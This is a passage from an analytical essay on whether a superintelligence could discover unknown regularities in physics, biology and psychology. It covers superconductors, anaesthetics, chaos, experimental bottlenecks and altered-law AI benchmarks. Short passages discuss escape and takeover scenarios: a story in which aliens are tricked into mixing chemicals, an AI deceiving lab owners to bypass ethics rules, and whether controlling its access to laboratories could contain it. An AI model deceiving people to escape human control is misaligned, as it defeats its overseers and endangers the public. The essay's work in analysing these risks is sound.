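Their objection has weakened somewhat since 2000. In 2014 theorists at Jilin University in China calculated that hydrogen sulphide, under more than a million atmospheres of pressure, would become a superconductor at a temperature between 191 and 204 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The next year Mikhail Eremets's group in Germany measured the transition at 203 kelvins, far above the previous record. The calculation relied on a mechanism that physicists had understood since 1957, so the superconductivity was an unforeseen effect of a known regularity.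 Theorists have had much less success predicting superconductivity in materials where the mechanism is disputed.

### Superconductors and anaesthetics

The copper-oxide superconductors are the best-known case of that kind. Before 1986 many physicists believed, on reasonable theoretical grounds, that superconductivity could not occur above 30 or 40 kelvins. In 1987 researchers found a copper oxide that superconducts up to 93 kelvins, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Manufacturers now sell these ceramics as tape, and in 2021 engineers in Massachusetts used hundreds of kilometres of it to build a powerful magnet for a fusion reactor.

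Laughlin and Pines wrote in 2000 that no problem in physics had received more attention with less concrete success than high-temperature superconductivity in copper oxides. Most specialists now think that magnetic interactions bind the electrons in these materials into pairs, whereas vibrations of the crystal do so in ordinary superconductors. Séamus Davis's group reported in 2022 that the strength of pairing in one copper oxide varied with the magnetic interaction roughly as theory predicted. In 2024, large calculations on a simplified model of these materials also produced superconductivity under about the right conditions. But specialists still had no agreed theory in 2025, and nobody could reliably use a new copper oxide's chemical formula to calculate the temperature at which it would stop superconducting.

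General anaesthesia is older and more widely used. Doctors have given inhaled anaesthetics for about 175 years without fully understanding how they work, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Demystifying the Molecular Mechanisms of General Anesthesia*. But they have long known that the potency of an inhaled anaesthetic rises with its solubility in fat. The review *General Anesthetics* describes this pattern, called the Meyer–Overton correlation, which holds remarkably well. Nitrous oxide is about 160 times less soluble in oil than halothane, and patients need about 140 times as much of it.

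The correlation suggested that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Other evidence suggests that they act on proteins instead. Mirror-image forms of the same drug dissolve equally well in fat but can differ in potency, and some fat-soluble compounds that should be anaesthetics are not. The membrane theory has persisted, and Live Science's *Anesthesia may work by targeting the fat in our brains* reported a new version of it, based on experiments in cells and fruit flies, as a possible full explanation of how anaesthetics work.

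In 2026 researchers know a good deal about the individual proteins that anaesthetics act on. Weill Cornell Medicine describes X-ray images of the anaesthetic sevoflurane in a small pocket of a bacterial sodium channel, a protein that lets sodium into a cell. The drug holds the channel in an inactive state, but loses this ability if a single amino acid in the pocket changes. The group has not yet shown this in mammals. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* found that the common anaesthetics each bind to many kinds of receptor, and concluded that a single crucial target is unlikely. It is still unclear which targets matter most for surgery, according to the review *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*.

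Evidence about how anaesthetics affect the whole brain conflicts. *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* (Trafton) reports an MIT study from March 2026 in which three drugs with different molecular targets all made animals' brains slower to settle after a sound. The researchers could not tell from this measure which drug an animal had received. But *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) argues that ketamine, one of the three drugs, produces a different kind of state. People made unresponsive by ketamine later described vivid experiences, while people given propofol or xenon did not. The slower settling may therefore be common to all anaesthetics without being what removes consciousness.

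Xenon is the closest medical parallel to the air conditioner's blueprint. Because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, a chemist in 1900 who knew its properties would have had no obvious reason to expect it to anaesthetize a patient. The chemist could have taken a hint from Meyer and Overton's pattern, since xenon dissolves quite well in fat. A rough regularity can therefore be enough to predict a new effect, even without an agreed explanation.

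### How much of the simplest cell is unexplained

Biologists can count some of what they don't know. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in California made JCVI-syn3.0, then the simplest cell in any laboratory, by removing almost every gene that a natural bacterium could do without. They synthesised the remaining DNA and put it into a cell, which grew and divided. According to JCVI's *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell*, it had 473 genes, and 149 of them, nearly a third, had no known function.

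Biologists knew more about some of the 149 genes with "no known function" than about others. According to Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, they could say something general about 84 of them, such as what class of reaction the gene's protein speeds up. They knew nothing about what the other genes, about 65 of them, do. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, classified the genes slightly differently and counted 79 that they could not place in even a broad category.

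Biologists have since explained many of these genes. They identified some by asking what an engineer would have to include in a cell, as Danchin and Fang recommended in *Unknown unknowns* (2016). For instance, a cell's chemical reactions produce some damaged molecules, so some genes probably clear them away. Biologists identified others through experiments. The original cell grew into irregular shapes, and JCVI researchers found that normal division required seven genes, including five whose functions had been unknown. In 2019, Breuer and colleagues counted 91 genes with unclear functions among the 452 protein-coding genes in syn3A, a slightly larger and healthier version of the cell. They counted 1,780 out of 4,637 in *E. coli*, one of the most thoroughly studied organisms.

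In 2026, Mushegian and colleagues examined 56 genes of syn3.0 that had no useful annotation. They suggested functions for 16 by comparing the predicted shapes and sequences of the genes' proteins with those of known proteins. Nobody has yet tested these suggestions in the laboratory. The team estimated that about 15 per cent of the cell's protein genes, or roughly 65, remain unexplained. By these figures, biologists have accounted for a little over half of the original 149 unexplained genes in ten years, although the counts use different criteria and many of the explanations are informed guesses.

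An unexplained gene does not necessarily point to an unknown principle. Most of the newly identified proteins seem to carry molecules through the cell's membrane or to resemble parts of bacterial immune systems, and Mushegian and colleagues describe the unexplained group as fairly ordinary bacterial proteins. Strangely, though, several genes the cell needs appear to encode broken versions of enzymes, and it is hard to see why a bacterium in a parasite-free broth should need immune genes. Some of these genes may matter only because removing them disturbs neighbouring genes.

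Researchers can also predict much about the cell without knowing what all its genes do. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated syn3A through a complete cycle of growth and division. The simulation averages over the motions of individual molecules, but its cycle still lasted within two minutes of the real one on average. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reports this result and adds that a 105-minute cycle took six days to compute. ScienceBlog reports that the modellers had to push the two new chromosomes apart with an artificial force, because nobody knows how this cell separates them. They also checked the model against experiments throughout, so its accuracy does not show that anyone could have designed the cell from theory.

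### Physical effects that evolution used first

Organisms evolved to use many physical effects long before anyone understood them. Electric rays were stunning their prey millions of years before Alessandro Volta built the first battery, which he compared to the ray's electric organ. Geckos climb glass using the faint attraction between all molecules, which physicists explained only in the 20th century. Natural selection doesn't require any understanding of these effects. It preserves variations that help an animal leave offspring, so an effect can come into use as soon as it gives a small advantage.

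The most surprising example, if it is real, is the magnetic compass of migrating birds. In 1978 Klaus Schulten and colleagues proposed that it depends on pairs of electrons. In the current version of the idea, blue light strikes a protein called cryptochrome in the bird's eye and makes an electron jump from one part of the protein to another. This leaves two unpaired electrons whose spins are linked. The pair switches rapidly between two joint states, at a rate that depends on its angle to the Earth's magnetic field, and each state tends to lead to a different chemical product. The bird would sense which way it is facing from the mix of products.

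The Earth's magnetic field could influence a chemical reaction in a bird because heat takes a while to disturb electron spins, and the reaction may finish first. The field changes the energy of an electron's spin by only about 6×10⁻⁹ eV, while the random energy of heat at a bird's body temperature is about 0.027 eV, more than four million times greater. A physicist who compared only these energies would have rejected a mechanism that is physically possible.

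The behavioural evidence for the idea is quite good. Robins need light of certain colours to use their compass, and very weak radio waves disorient them. Both would be odd if the compass were a tiny iron needle. Theory predicts that radio waves above roughly 116 megahertz should have no effect, and experiments with blackcaps published in 2022 and 2023 found disruption at around 80 megahertz and none at around 145. In 2021 a team from Oldenburg, Oxford and elsewhere showed that cryptochrome from robins responds to magnetic fields in a test tube, and that the response disappeared when they altered the amino acids that pass the electron along.

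But the fields in that test tube were far stronger than the Earth's, and nobody has seen the process at work in a living bird or traced the signal from the protein to the brain. Some of the radio waves that disturbed robins were also weaker than the theory can easily explain. Supporters had pointed to magnetic responses in fruit flies, but a team that tested nearly 100,000 flies in 2023 found none. In 2025 David Keays's group reported that magnetic fields activate the balance system of pigeons even in darkness, which suggests that electric currents in the inner ear play a role. Birds may have more than one magnetic sense, and the quantum compass remains the leading but unproven explanation for small songbirds.

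Evolution shows that a process with no understanding can find useful effects by trial and error, though it had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to work with. It still missed many useful effects. No animal communicates by radio or runs on uranium, for example. Evolution can build only from materials that a body can make, and each step has to be useful, or at least harmless, to the animal. A designer without those restrictions could try designs that evolution never reached.

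### The human mind

Yudkowsky's first argument for strong uncontainability was that psychology is a rich and partly unmapped domain, and Anderson gives a reason to agree. He wrote that there are surely more levels of organisation between human behaviour and DNA than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, and that each may need its own concepts. Physicists needed 30 years to explain superconductivity, so there is no reason to expect a complete theory of the brain soon.

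People still discover odd facts about their own minds by accident. In 2015 a photograph of a blue and black dress spread around the world because a large share of viewers saw it as white and gold. Scientists had studied colour vision for well over a century, but nobody had designed an image that divided people so sharply. Researchers have also used machines to find such effects deliberately. In 2023 a team at Google showed people pairs of photographs, altered almost imperceptibly to mislead an image-recognition program, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. People's choices matched the program's slightly more often than chance would predict, though the participants did not know why.

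One reason to doubt that psychology holds a surprise comparable to the copper oxide superconductors is that salespeople, preachers, seducers and generals have been trying to influence others for thousands of years, with strong incentives to find anything that works. The effects that researchers have measured carefully are mostly modest. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that contacting voters had, on average, no effect on which candidate they chose in a general election. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic studies of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, with 126 trials run by government teams. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 in the government trials.

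Unlike superconductors, people also notice manipulation and adapt to it. A trick that worked on everybody would soon become widely known, and some people would learn to resist it. People differ from one another far more than samples of the same alloy do.

Averages like these describe only what people have tried, so they cannot exclude a rare strategy that works very well. Psychologists were once fairly pessimistic about arguing people out of conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced believers' confidence in their chosen theory by about 20 per cent, and the change lasted at least two months. The model did this mainly by answering each person's reasons with specific evidence. The effect was larger than many experts expected, but it came from patient, well-informed argument and does not seem to require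 any hidden feature of the mind. The evidence better supports the view that a superintelligence would be a very good persuader than the view that it would find a phrase or image that controls people outright.

### Whether an unknown regularity would be useful

Sceptics can accept the points above about complexity and see them as reasons to worry less. If cells and brains are too complicated to predict, they are also difficult to control, and an AI system that discovered a new pattern in them might not be able to do much with it. Medicine supports this argument, since about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, often after years of promising results in cells and animals. Chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly into large ones, makes systems such as the weather even harder to control.

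Even a real, strong regularity can be hard to use. The copper oxides are brittle, and manufacturers spent decades learning to turn them into flexible tape. Laughlin and Pines describe how several kinds of order compete inside such materials, with subtle differences determining which one dominates. Anaesthesia has similar complications. Kordas notes that, near the point where patients stop responding, a small increase in propofol can abruptly reorganise brain activity, and that patients wake up at a different concentration from the one at which they went under.

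But the protectorates that Laughlin and Pines describe count against the sceptics. A pattern that hardly depends on microscopic details will be the same in dirty and clean samples, so it is easy to rely on. Anaesthetics, for example, work on practically every patient, although no two brains are wired the same way. Most of the regularities that people have exploited in complicated systems are robust in this way, and there is no obvious reason why people should have found all the robust ones.

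Control does not always require a full model, either. Trafton reports that the MIT researchers are developing a device that would read a patient's brain waves and adjust the dose automatically. It would only need to track whether the brain was becoming more or less stable, without a model of how each drug works. A thermostat likewise keeps a house warm without a model of the weather. The sceptics' argument is therefore much weaker against an agent that can take measurements and correct small mistakes as it goes than against a plan that has to work the first time on a system its designer has never been able to test.

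## How much can be learned from data without new experiments

People also disagree about how many measurements a superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky gave an extreme answer in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story in which humans stand for an AI system and aliens stand for us. The stars begin to flicker, and the flickering encodes pictures of another universe at one bit per second. Each frame takes a month and a half to arrive, and the people on this version of Earth, whose average IQ is 140, have a decade to study it before the next. Within a few frames they have worked out much of the other universe's physics. They eventually trick its slow-thinking inhabitants into mixing chemicals that give humanity a foothold there.

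Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information available to him. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The reasoner might favor Newton's theory, but general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

### Counting evidence in bits

One bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds. A reasoner who starts with a billion equally likely hypotheses needs about 30 bits to single one out, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses a scheme called Solomonoff induction, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favours the short ones. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L). After the reasoner has seen some data D, the odds between hypotheses A and B, measured in bits,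 are

log₂(odds of A over B) = L(B) − L(A) + log₂[P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The difference in length favors the shorter program, and the logarithm at the end favors the program that predicts the data more accurately. If A's program is 1,000 bits longer than B's, the evidence must favor A by 1,000 bits before the two are equally probable.

A webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds over seven million bits. The equations of general relativity are short enough that a program for them might take a few thousand bits. By this count, three frames hold far more information than is needed to pick out the theory. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer could carry out in full, only to show how far human scientists are from the theoretical limit.

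But most of those bits have no bearing on gravity. Where A and B predict the same pixels, the ratio in the formula is one and its logarithm is zero, so a million more frames would not help decide between them.

### What a camera can detect of gravity

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made this objection in detail, starting with Newton's theory. Suppose that two apples of 0.1 kilograms each are half a metre apart. The gravitational force between them is

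F = Gm²/r² ≈ 2.7×10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds, the gravity between the apples would move each one by about 1.3 nanometres, the width of roughly ten atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On video, the apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall as Newton did, the reasoner has to assume an unseen object more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

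Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody performs an experiment like that by accident, so ordinary footage will not contain one.

The effects of relativity are much smaller still. Near a body of mass M and radius R, they change Newton's results by a fraction of roughly GM/Rc², where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is

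GM/Rc² = 3.99×10¹⁴ / (6.37×10⁶ × 8.99×10¹⁶) ≈ 7×10⁻¹⁰.

At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. The relativistic correction to that distance is about 15 picometres, a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If the video is 1,000 pixels wide and shows a scene one metre across, each pixel covers a millimetre. Good software might locate the apple to a hundredth of a pixel, which is still over 600,000 times too coarse to detect the correction.

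Averaging over many drops would reduce the error only in proportion to the square root of their number, so the reasoner would need more than 400 billion drops. Even then, it could not recognise the correction. Gravity weakens with height, and raising the apple by 2.2 millimetres changes its acceleration by the same fraction. Unless the reasoner already knew the Earth's mass and its own distance from the Earth's centre to about ten digits, it would attribute the difference to errors in those values.

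### Considering a theory and having evidence for it

Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, so these figures do not refute what he wrote. But titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would also give the theory a fairly high probability, and points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations without deducing anything.

A reasoner can give a short theory some weight before seeing any evidence for it. How much weight general relativity deserves depends partly on the mathematics the reasoner starts with. Newton's law takes fewer symbols for a reasoner who assumes that space is flat, but one used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural. There is also a hint in the way the apples fall at the same rate whatever they weigh, as they would seem to in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began from that observation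 in 1907. So Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, is plausible for an ideal reasoner.

It is also much less useful than it sounds, because an agent that wants to build something needs to know which of its hypotheses is true, and the video is not enough to determine that. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's article are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so any reasoner that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

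A real superintelligence would have far more than three frames to work with, as titotal accepts. It could read all published science, which history suggests contains a good deal that nobody has noticed. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory allowed, by 38 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree; the modern figure is 43 arcseconds). Bernhard Riemann had already worked out the kind of geometry needed to explain the anomaly, but nobody explained it correctly until Einstein did in 1915. A superintelligence might have done so decades earlier without any new observations.

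Le Verrier's explanation was an undiscovered planet near the Sun. This was reasonable, since he had predicted the position of Neptune in 1846 from similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers spent decades looking for the new planet. A superintelligence in 1860 could have listed general relativity as a possible explanation, but somebody would still have had to search the sky with a telescope to rule out the planet.

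In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others linked poor blood flow to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that makes fingers turn cold and white. Few people had read both groups of papers. A small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients with Raynaud's. An AI system that had read everything could presumably find many such connections, including some that involve higher-level regularities nobody had recognised. Doctors would still have to test these promising guesses on patients.

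### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Some things remain unpredictable however well a reasoner uses its data. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement, δ₀, grows exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here λ measures how quickly the system magnifies errors. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the forecast is useful until

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, each additional hour of forecast requires the forecaster to multiply the precision of the starting measurement by the same factor.

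In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round posts, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball is slightly to one side of its expected path, it meets the curved post at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next post, the error in its predicted position has grown at least fivefold. Knowing the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre is enough to predict the ball's path for about three bounces. Knowing it to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, extends this to about 12 bounces, because an error of one atomic width multiplied by 5¹² is 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a post.

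Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle alone is much less strict and would allow someone to predict about 22 bounces, though no amount of intelligence would let anyone predict the thirtieth. But 12 bounces is a reasonable practical limit, because steel surfaces consist of vibrating atoms.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to the weather. Forecasts are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past years. If errors double every day and a half, ten more days of useful forecasts would require measurements about 100 times as precise. The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, since errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

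The present limit of about ten days on weather forecasts may not be final. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, at the University of Washington, adjusted the starting conditions of a machine-learning weather model and produced skilful forecasts for more than 30 days. They used the weather that followed to make the adjustments, so nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance. But their work suggests that better measurements could extend forecasts well beyond ten days.

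Chaos also leaves many averages predictable, as AI Impacts, the research group behind Heninger's work, acknowledges. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The air conditioner relies on such an average. Its refrigerant boils at the same temperature every time, even though the molecules collide chaotically and nobody could predict where one of them will be a millionth of a second later. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the averages shift unpredictably. Still, chaos is a much better reason to doubt that a superintelligence could foresee particular events than that it could find useful regularities.

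### Prediction and control

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence might not be able to predict their responses. One reader replies that many ordinary people already manipulate others very well. A salesperson can watch a customer's face and adjust, without needing to predict the customer's thoughts an hour ahead.

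A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* makes this point more generally, arguing that an agent able to react quickly can manage with poor predictions. The control systems of experimental fusion reactors do this when they hold a turbulent plasma in place. Good pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time. As Heninger himself points out, they catch it on the flippers and avoid the chaotic part of the table. In the game with three posts, suppose a machine could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back on course. Errors would grow only fivefold between corrections, so the machine could keep the ball within a millimetre of its path indefinitely by correcting it to within a fifth of a millimetre each time.

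Sensitivity to small changes can even help someone steer a system. The gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes the path of a spacecraft chaotic in some regions. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used this to send ISEE-3, a satellite built to study the solar wind, past the Moon five times and on to a comet with small amounts of leftover fuel.

This is a strong objection to the idea that chaos severely limits what intelligence can achieve. But the engineers had to track ISEE-3 and correct its course, and they already understood gravity. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson notes that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. An agent can therefore make up for poor predictions with frequent measurements, but it can't control the system if it lacks both good predictions and frequent measurements.

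### How much experiments slow research down

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he suggests applying the same economic reasoning to the "marginal returns to intelligence". Progress might still be limited by a lack of data, the time it takes to grow cells or build machines, the need for other people's permission, chaos, and the laws of physics. Lack of data already limits particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

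Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half the field's progress, and thinks many of these could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one. Experiments take time, and scientists have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

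In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict that its effects will take decades to unfold. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains their view that progress comes from a long exchange between research and practical use, which a laboratory cannot carry out alone. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. In medicine, for example, doctors often cannot find out what a drug does to people without giving it to them.

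Learning by doing can be fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI models now improve at mathematics and programming by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. They expect progress in biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put numbers on this for a typical three-year project. It consists of 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory, of which three are spent waiting for biological processes that nobody can hurry. From the fastest examples in the literature, they estimate that future AI could speed up the mental work 100 times and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times. The project would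 then take

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

That is ten times faster, but even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce the total to three months. Seven of the eight senior researchers the team consulted thought the estimate for carrying out experiments was too high. One pointed out that a study of an effect three months after treatment has to last at least three months.

The same arithmetic applies to any field. If a fraction f of the work cannot go faster, AI cannot speed up the whole by more than 1/f. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guessed that thinking accounts for perhaps 90 per cent of what holds back pure mathematics, which makes f 10 per cent and the maximum speedup ten times. Mathematics in 2026 has moved faster than that, so 10 per cent was probably too high. Duraisamy did warn that the proportions could change as AI improved.

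A more important weakness of these estimates is that they assume scientists will keep running the same experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out larger changes, such as replacing experiments with simulations. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) instead divide research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and multiply the productivity of the four stages. They also warn that slow testing may hold back the whole process. But because their formula multiplies the stages, better ideas make every test more valuable, whereas in Hebenstreit's sum they only save thinking time.

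Economists disagree about how much the need for experiments limits AI research, which ought to be an easy case because most of its experiments run on computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to ten years of data from four AI companies. In one, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. The other took account of the growing size of the most advanced AI models, and found that researchers and computing power were both necessary. If the second is right, a million automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues still considered the evidence mixed in September 2026, and noted that training a leading model can take three months or more.

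That month, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how much improvements in AI were speeding up AI research. Each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities seemed to make research about 9 per cent more productive. By their calculation, this gain would have to reach 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They stress that the 9 per cent figure is rough and has been rising.

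### Ways around the bottleneck

A superintelligence could choose its experiments better than people do. An experiment with two possible outcomes provides at most one bit of information on average, so even a perfect experimenter needs about 30 of them to pick one hypothesis out of a billion. If each experiment rules out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses, the search takes about 72 experiments, and if each rules out one per cent, it takes about 2,000. The possible gain depends on how wasteful human experiments are, and in poorly understood fields they may be very wasteful. An experiment that measures thousands of things at once, as genetic sequencing does, can also provide far more than one bit.

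An AI system could also run many experiments at the same time. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry laboratory that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a person could. This helps less when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten three-month rounds run in sequence take two and a half years, however many laboratories there are. If each round has only two possible outcomes, somebody with enough equipment could instead run all 1,023 possible experiments at once and use only the relevant results. That works only when no experiment needs a material, cell or animal that an earlier one produces.

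Simulations can replace some experiments, as they did when theorists predicted that hydrogen sulphide would become a superconductor under pressure. But they are not always faster. The computer model of the minimal cell, for example, ran far more slowly than the cell itself. A simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so it can reveal an unforeseen effect of known laws but not a new fundamental law. It will also miss any higher-level regularity that depends on details it leaves out.

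A new method sometimes removes a delay that looked unavoidable. One automated laboratory in Hebenstreit's survey cut the baking time for ceramic samples from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. Amodei expects intelligence to produce more of these shortcuts over time, such as replacing animal experiments with experiments on cells. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair criticism of precise limits like the three months in Hebenstreit's example, but a less convincing reason to expect the need for experiments to disappear, since a new method also has to be tested before anyone can trust it.

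Some of the delay comes from rules that protect people. Ethics committees take 50 to 138 days on average to approve a study, according to research cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues, and clinical trials take years. A superintelligence that did not care about human welfare could ignore these rules if it had its own laboratory or could deceive someone who had one. Estimates based on law-abiding scientists may therefore understate how fast it could work.

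If a dangerous AI needed experiments, people could restrict it by controlling its access to laboratories and equipment, even without understanding its plans. One reader of Heninger's pinball article argues for this approach, comparing it to controlling a fire's fuel supply. Another replies that scientists needed only two days to design an mRNA vaccine from what they already knew, although testing and manufacturing it took most of a year. The second reader also doubts that everyone will keep AI away from the equipment it needs, because many people are already trying to give it more.

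## Experiments on machines that discover or use unfamiliar laws

Researchers cannot directly test whether an AI system would find a law that no human knows, because they do not know the correct answer. Instead, they can write a simulation with its own laws and let the system experiment inside it. In an altered-law test, the simulated physics differs from ours, and researchers check whether the system finds the difference. Most systems in these tests are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can now also write programs and plan experiments.

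### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's law

A system can predict a world accurately without having found its laws. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, trained a model on millions of simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones, and became very good at it. The team then trained it a little further to report the force on a planet, and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. If the model had absorbed Newton's law, the search should have returned something close to

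F = G·m₁·m₂/r².

The model had a different law for each set of planetary systems, each with its own errors, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on whether AI could make a breakthrough like Einstein's. Sendhil Mullainathan, a member of the team, thinks AI models cannot yet work out a general picture of the world from sparse data.

The model was in a similar position to Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. An astronomer can use Kepler's curves to predict where Mars will be next year, but not to work out how Jupiter pulls Mars off course or how a spacecraft moves while its engine is firing. An agent that has only a good predictor can exploit a regularity in situations like those it has seen, but may fail in new ones.

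This was a rather unfavourable test, though. The model could only observe, and could not move a planet to see what would happen. Its training also rewarded only correct predictions of the next position, so it did not particularly favour a single law that covers every case.

### Letting the model choose the experiments

Altered-law tests remove both handicaps by letting the model run experiments and asking it to state the law. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task changes a textbook law, for example by altering the exponent on distance in Newton's law of gravity. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues note in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) that the best models solved about 30 per cent of the complex tasks, and that even slight noise in the measurements halved their performance. Zheng's team also found that giving the stronger models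 a tool for running code could make them perform worse, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

NewtonBench gives a model the relevant quantities and keeps the general form of the original law. Nägele and Marquardt (2025) gave the model much less information in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*. Their program, SciExplorer, lets OpenAI's GPT-5 run simulated experiments, write code and look at graphs for up to 100 steps. When the hidden system was a damped double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, with friction), they told the model only that the system had two coordinates and asked it to write a program that behaved the same way.

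GPT-5 typically plotted a few runs, looked for signs such as symmetry or decay, and then fitted candidate equations to the accelerations. In all but three of the mechanical systems, at least one of its five attempts found the correct model. Each attempt took between a few minutes and an hour and a half. Nägele and Marquardt, both theoretical physicists, think this is already faster than an expert.

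However, most of these systems obey ordinary physics, and the model did worse on those that do not. In one, the equation for a wave φ contained the invented term sin(0.1|φ|²)φ, and six attempts produced only approximations. Nägele and Marquardt explain that GPT-5 has learned from human writing which laws are likely. This lets it search an enormous space of possible equations quickly, but it also biases the search towards known laws, which limits its ability to find unknown ones.

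### DiscoverPhysics

Wiemann and colleagues designed DiscoverPhysics, released in May 2026, to penalize that bias. It consists of 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics. In one, gravity weakens exponentially with distance. In others, space itself pushes everything in one direction, or the force between two particles changes over time. The model is told that the laws may differ from those of our universe, but not how. In each round it places test particles, chooses their speeds and other properties, and decides when to measure them. The results contain random noise.

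After at most 16 rounds, the model must submit a program that predicts how particles move and a short written explanation. To pass, the model needs a program with a normalised error below 10 per cent on new particles and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model scores the explanation against a marking scheme written by people.

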